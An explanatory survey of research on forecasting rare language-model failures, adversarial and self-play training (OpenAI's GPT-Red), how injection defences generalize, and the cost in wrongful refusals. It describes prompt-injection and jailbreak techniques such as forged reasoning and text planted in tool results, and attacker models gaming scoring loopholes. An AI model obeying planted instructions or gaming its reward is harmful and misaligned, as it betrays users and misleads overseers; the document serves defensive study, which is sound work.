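Prompts that never failed in a test can have very different chances of failing, and a count of failures misses these differences. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these chances to predict failures at a larger scale. They estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

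Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions

−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ

when n is large. The researchers fit the constants c and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the curve. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.03% and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1.8%. The quantity −ln Q has then halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will work about 14% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 37%. A test that sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would very probably have found no failures.

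Jones and colleagues tested this with questions about 19 dangerous substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 questions meant to draw out information that Claude models should withhold. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

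Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the results. The difference shows that it helps to focus on the highest probabilities, since typical prompts reveal little about the worst ones.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but only roughly indicates whether a reply gives useful help. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

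The method relies on ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can shift the whole curve, and a small test may contain nothing from the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular chatbot receives billions of prompts. They suggest the curve would extend further but have not tested this.

They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues, who repeated this kind of forecast with their own estimates, similarly divided the 7,725 rewordings at random into a test set and a deployment set, so most requests had versions in both. The accurate forecasts they report therefore apply to new wordings of requests that had already been tested.

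Jones and colleagues describe the attackers in their misuse experiments as non-adaptive. The forecast might be right about the worst of 100,000 random prompts, but an adaptive attacker could find a worse one within the first hundred.

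## Whether training on known attacks protects against unknown ones

Developers also train their models on the attacks they find. In adversarial training, a developer searches for attacks that make a model fail, trains the model to respond well to them, and usually repeats the search on the improved model. The aim is to find weights θ that reach

min over θ of E[max over x in A of L(x, θ)],

where A is the set of attacks that the search can produce for a given task, and L(x, θ) measures how badly the model responds to attack x. The inner part finds the worst attack in A, and the outer part adjusts the model to resist it. The formula places no limit on how badly the model responds to an attack that is not in A, so its resistance to such attacks depends on how the training generalizes.

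### Four ways an attack can be new

An attack can differ from the training data in several ways, and each calls for its own test.

| Test | What the developer keeps out of training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | Particular texts, but not their technique | Another false claim of authority |
| New kinds | A whole technique | Forged reasoning, for a model that has never trained on it |
| New domains | A tool, task or setting | A familiar trick in a calendar entry, after training on emails |
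| New attackers | The person or program that writes the attacks | People attack a model that trained on a program's attacks |

A developer who splits one collection of attacks at random tests the model only on new examples. This is usually the easiest of the four tests to pass, because every technique and tool in the test also appears in training. A new domain can be much harder even when the attacker stays the same. TAP's best trigger against Gemini 2.5 worked about half the time in email but nearly every time in the calendar, which the training examples did not include.

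### The design of GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker model and several defender models learn at the same time by competing. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest published run of reinforcement learning for safety. It used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red's weights began as those of GPT-5.5. Each round of self-play has six steps:

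1. The training program picks a task, such as searching the web, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plant text, such as a search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
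6. The program scores both models and updates their weights.

The attacker may edit only one tool response or a few files that an outsider could plausibly change. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content it is editing. After a trial, it sometimes also sees everything the defender did and the defender's token probabilities, which is more than most real attackers would learn. OpenAI built most of the tasks by converting ones it already used to train its models' abilities, so the adversarial training covers much of the work the models learn to do.

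For prompt injections, the attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns a reward by ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or by helping only with the harmless part.

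Programs and language models check the format, length and position of each attack, because an attacker can otherwise win by cheating, for example by changing parts of the defender's surroundings that no outsider could reach. Invalid attacks earn nothing. For jailbreaks, one further filter rejects prompts in which the attacker supplies the forbidden material and only asks for a change to it, such as a translation, because the reply would give the user no new information. Another rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

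Attackers found loopholes in some of the scoring rules. In one task, the system message banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the scoring program counted Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly used such ambiguities. Such a win exposes a fault in the test, so training on it may teach the defender nothing useful.

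In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, much like the loss of variety that Tava measured with Attack Diversity Retention. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. If each defender resists a different kind of attack, no single strategy beats them all, and the attacker has to find each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tested this with nine defenders with fixed weights. Attacks that had succeeded against one defender did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. A count of techniques would be stronger evidence of variety, because small details of wording can also stop an attack from transferring.

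Training the attacker and defender together through self-play had other benefits. When only the attacker learned, it did well against the defender it trained against but worse against others, and it was more likely to rely on a few strategies. In self-play, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker had not forgotten its old methods. Defenders also became more robust when trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one, even if the fixed attacker could revise its attacks.

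### What GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI trained several earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors and used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. The table groups the main results by what was new to the model.

| Test | New to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger GPT-Red attacks, withheld datasets and agentic coding | Examples, tasks and one domain | Resisted more than 50% on every set, and up to 89% |
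| New GPT-Red attacks in scenarios from the public injection competition | Scenarios and goals | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Stored attacks by people in that competition | Attackers | None succeeded |
| Forged reasoning | Probably only the examples | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

For the first of these tests, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack worked on a defender. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each broad domain, such as web search, and excluded all agentic coding from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted most of the attacks in every set, so its training carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks.

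A model that scores just above 50% still fails often, although labeling errors make a score of 100% impossible on some test sets. The test attacks are also unusually strong, so the model should fail less often against typical ones. But the way the attacks were selected may exaggerate the improvement over older models. An attack chosen because it succeeded against one model may exploit weaknesses specific to that model, so it could work less well on any other model, whatever its training.

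The gain on forged reasoning is the largest, but it is the weakest evidence about unknown kinds of attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this technique and GPT-Red continued to use it, so GPT-5.6 almost certainly trained on examples of it. Ye and colleagues found the technique independently. The test attacks came from another attacker that specialized in forged reasoning, so they were probably new examples of a familiar kind. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the gain. The result does show that training can nearly remove a weakness that once let almost every attempt succeed.

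None of OpenAI's splits removed a whole technique from training. The company could have trained one version of the model without any forged reasoning and tested it on forged reasoning. That would have directly measured protection against a new kind of attack, as Feng and colleagues' tests did for guard models.

In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards outside the model. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of these scenarios, compared with 13% for people. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the scenarios were new to it but the attacker was not. The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red would eventually break could be higher.

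The human participants were new attackers, but they had written their attacks for older models. GPT-5.6 resisted all of these attacks, though one was mistakenly graded as a success. Neither test had an attacker who was new to GPT-5.6 and could also adapt to it. FAR.AI's jailbreak trials came closer to meeting both conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in those trials, but they tested a different kind of attack and had a limited budget.

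Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on attacks in images, attacks over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The results in the table are therefore limited evidence about these attacks. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time.

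### How broad the training attacks need to be

GPT-Red's developers tried to make its attacks varied because narrow training protects unevenly. Mazeika and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, gave an early demonstration with a model of seven billion parameters. They trained it against one attack, a gradient search for strings of tokens. They kept a pool of 180 strings and went on optimizing them as the model changed, so that it could not simply memorize them. For an attack x that aims at a harmful opening t, the training lowered

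−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(refusal | x),

which makes the harmful opening less probable and a fixed refusal more probable. A further term preserved the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions.

The gradient search succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained on its attacks, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust open-weight models of the time. The trained model also resisted every other attack in the study better than a similar model without the training. But the training helped less against methods unlike the gradient search, including PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts.

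In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues (2026) break jailbreaks down into component skills and find that later attacks often reuse and recombine skills from earlier ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the same study found that robustness to unseen jailbreaks improved as the training data covered more skills, even when the number of examples stayed the same. If so, many attacks that look new are combinations of familiar skills, and a developer can prepare for them without seeing them. But a model that resists each skill separately may still fail against the combination, and covering known skills may not help against an attack that relies on a new one.

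Training on narrow data may have made one model more vulnerable to a kind of prompt injection it had not seen. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on stored attacks and new ones from RL-Hammer, the attacker that learns from success alone. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

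This result is a warning about one family of attack, but the average over the unseen families of stored attack moved in the opposite direction. The next table gives that average and two other measures for the original model, the trained model and a version that also learned to reason about the user's task. The adaptive attacker is an evolutionary search.

| Measure | Original model | Trained on attacks | Trained on attacks and reasoning |
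|---|---|---|---|
| Success of unseen stored attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Success of the adaptive attacker | 57.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |

The training helped overall but apparently made one weakness worse. Chance may explain part of the five-point rise, since the stored tests used only 420 attacked cases. The comparison also doesn't show that the two templates caused the rise. Testing this would require a third model with the same amount of training on more varied attacks.

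He and colleagues tested variety in another experiment. They had a language model describe the strategy of each attack, built a list of known strategies, and rewarded the attacker for new attacks that the list explained poorly. They then trained a new defender on the attacks from each of five phases. With this reward, attacks from a family outside the training data succeeded in 50% of cases against the first defender and 20% against the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. These trends favour variety, but the last defender trained with the reward did no better than the first trained without it, so the evidence that variety produces a better defender is weak.

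Reasoning had a clearer effect. The model learned to check before each action whether the action followed from the user's request, which an attacker cannot rewrite. With the same kind of attack data, this check cut the success rate of unseen stored attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. How a model learns to respond to attacks may therefore matter as much as how many kinds it sees. The full method, which combines this check with varied attacks and reinforcement learning, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10% on two small models.

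### A fix that moved the weakness

Anthropic had a related problem with a much larger model. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that training early versions to recognize injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted into a message.

Suppose a user pastes a stranger's email into a message and asks for a summary. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results may treat instructions elsewhere, including those in the email, as safe. The tag that marks the message as the user's makes this mistake more likely. This is only one possible explanation, but if it is right, the failure is an ordinary case of mismatched generalization. Planted instructions in the training data would have appeared in one position, and the model would have learned to distrust them only there.

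The weakness seems to have survived in some form. Anthropic reports that the released model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A developer who looked only at the average over the existing tests would have missed this. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers that they may notice the model obeying instructions in pasted text, and advises them to mark such text. That helps only when an application can tell which part of a message the user pasted.

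### Blind spots that attacker and defender share

Wallace and colleagues hope that self-play will reinforce itself. A more robust defender gives the attacker a harder problem to learn from, and the stronger attacker then finds better training data, which makes the next defender more robust. Their experiments support the early stages of this cycle. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy, fell when the defender learned to resist it, and rose again when it found another. Each successive GPT model has also done better against GPT-Red.

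GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 may miss the same kinds of attack, because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's own models. If GPT-Red never generates a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 will not train on it. Testing GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red will not reveal the gap either, because GPT-Red's success rate would fall towards zero whether GPT-5.6 had become robust in general or only against the attacks GPT-Red can write. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct injections is consistent with either explanation.

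An attacking model can also benefit from sharing an origin with its target. Forged reasoning works because it imitates the way the target thinks, and a closely related model can imitate that more easily. GPT-Red's precursor found this weakness even though the whole GPT-5 family seems to have shared it at first. So models can discover flaws that they have themselves, at least when a program can detect and reward success.

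Other blind spots come from the training setup, and another company's model would have them too if it were trained the same way. GPT-Red can edit one tool response or a few files in a task, so it is unlikely to learn attacks that work only when text is split between sources, such as an email and a web page. The filter for plausible conversations keeps the training realistic, but it removes strange-looking jailbreaks, a kind of unusual prompt that real attackers can still use. If the judge failed to recognize a disguised harmful answer, the attacker would also get no reward for eliciting it.

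The best check is an attacker with a different origin and different rules. Success rates alone are not enough to compare attackers. GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than people did, yet Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Narrower attackers likewise found three techniques that AutoPI's sweep had missed. A more informative measure would be the number of techniques that worked for people but never for GPT-Red.

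Developers are trying to find a wider range of attacks. Google DeepMind rewards its automated attacker for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate a model, not for new wordings, according to Damianakis and Psounis. OpenAI continues to use human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red. Defenses will probably keep improving against attacks that the rules allow and the attacker can write. For other attacks, the case for a flywheel depends on whether training generalizes, and the evidence that it does is strongest for new examples and domains and weakest for new kinds of attack.

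### The cost in harmless requests

A model can also become harder to attack by getting worse at harmless tasks. In the study by He and colleagues, training on attacks reduced the number of harmless tasks the model completed from 60 to 48 out of 97, and adding the reasoning step raised it to 53. The model Mazeika and colleagues trained scored 6.0 on a general conversation test, compared with 6.5 for a similar model from the same base.

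Even a small rise in wrong refusals can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks. Training that cuts the attacks' success rate from 10% to 1% prevents nine successful attacks a day. If it also raises wrong refusals by a tenth of a percentage point, the assistant turns away about 1,000 more harmless requests a day. That may be justified if the nine attacks would have stolen private data, but not if they would only have produced rude poems.

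OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 became more robust without losing any general ability, and that the company also tested the model for over-refusal. Rewarding the defender for finishing its task probably helped. Training in the smaller studies provided less incentive to remain useful under attack, and small models may also be worse at distinguishing attacks from ordinary content.

In Anthropic's computer security tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious ones least often. Separate classifiers screen security-related requests to Opus 5.5, and Anthropic has temporarily given them a wider safety margin while it works to reduce their false alarms. None of these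 results isolates the effect of adversarial training.

With prompt injections, the same mistake can mean ignoring an instruction that the user wanted the agent to follow. For example, a user may ask an agent to work through a to-do list in a shared document. The steps are then in outside content, so a model that accepts only actions it can derive from the user's request alone might refuse them all. A model that accepts every step would also accept one that an attacker had added.

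### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Because training does not stop every attack, developers also limit the damage that a successful attack can cause. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that month, explains that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more of a user's work. Such an agent clicks and types in the user's own browser, so an attacker who controls it can do much of what the user can.

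Damianakis and Psounis describe training as the base layer of the large developers' defences, with classifiers, checks on permitted actions and requests for the user's confirmation on top. If an agent has to ask the user before it sends money, a new kind of injection may deceive the model without any money being sent. Some designs go further by fixing the agent's plan before it reads outside content, so planted text cannot change it. These limits are most useful against kinds of attack that training has missed, because they do not depend on recognizing the attack.

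They also restrict what the agent can do for its user. Damianakis and Psounis replayed injections that had succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B, this time with three such systems around the model. In 351 scenarios, between 2.6% and 8.3% of them still worked, and attacks adapted to each system would probably have succeeded more often. The systems also lowered the agent's success on harmless tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.
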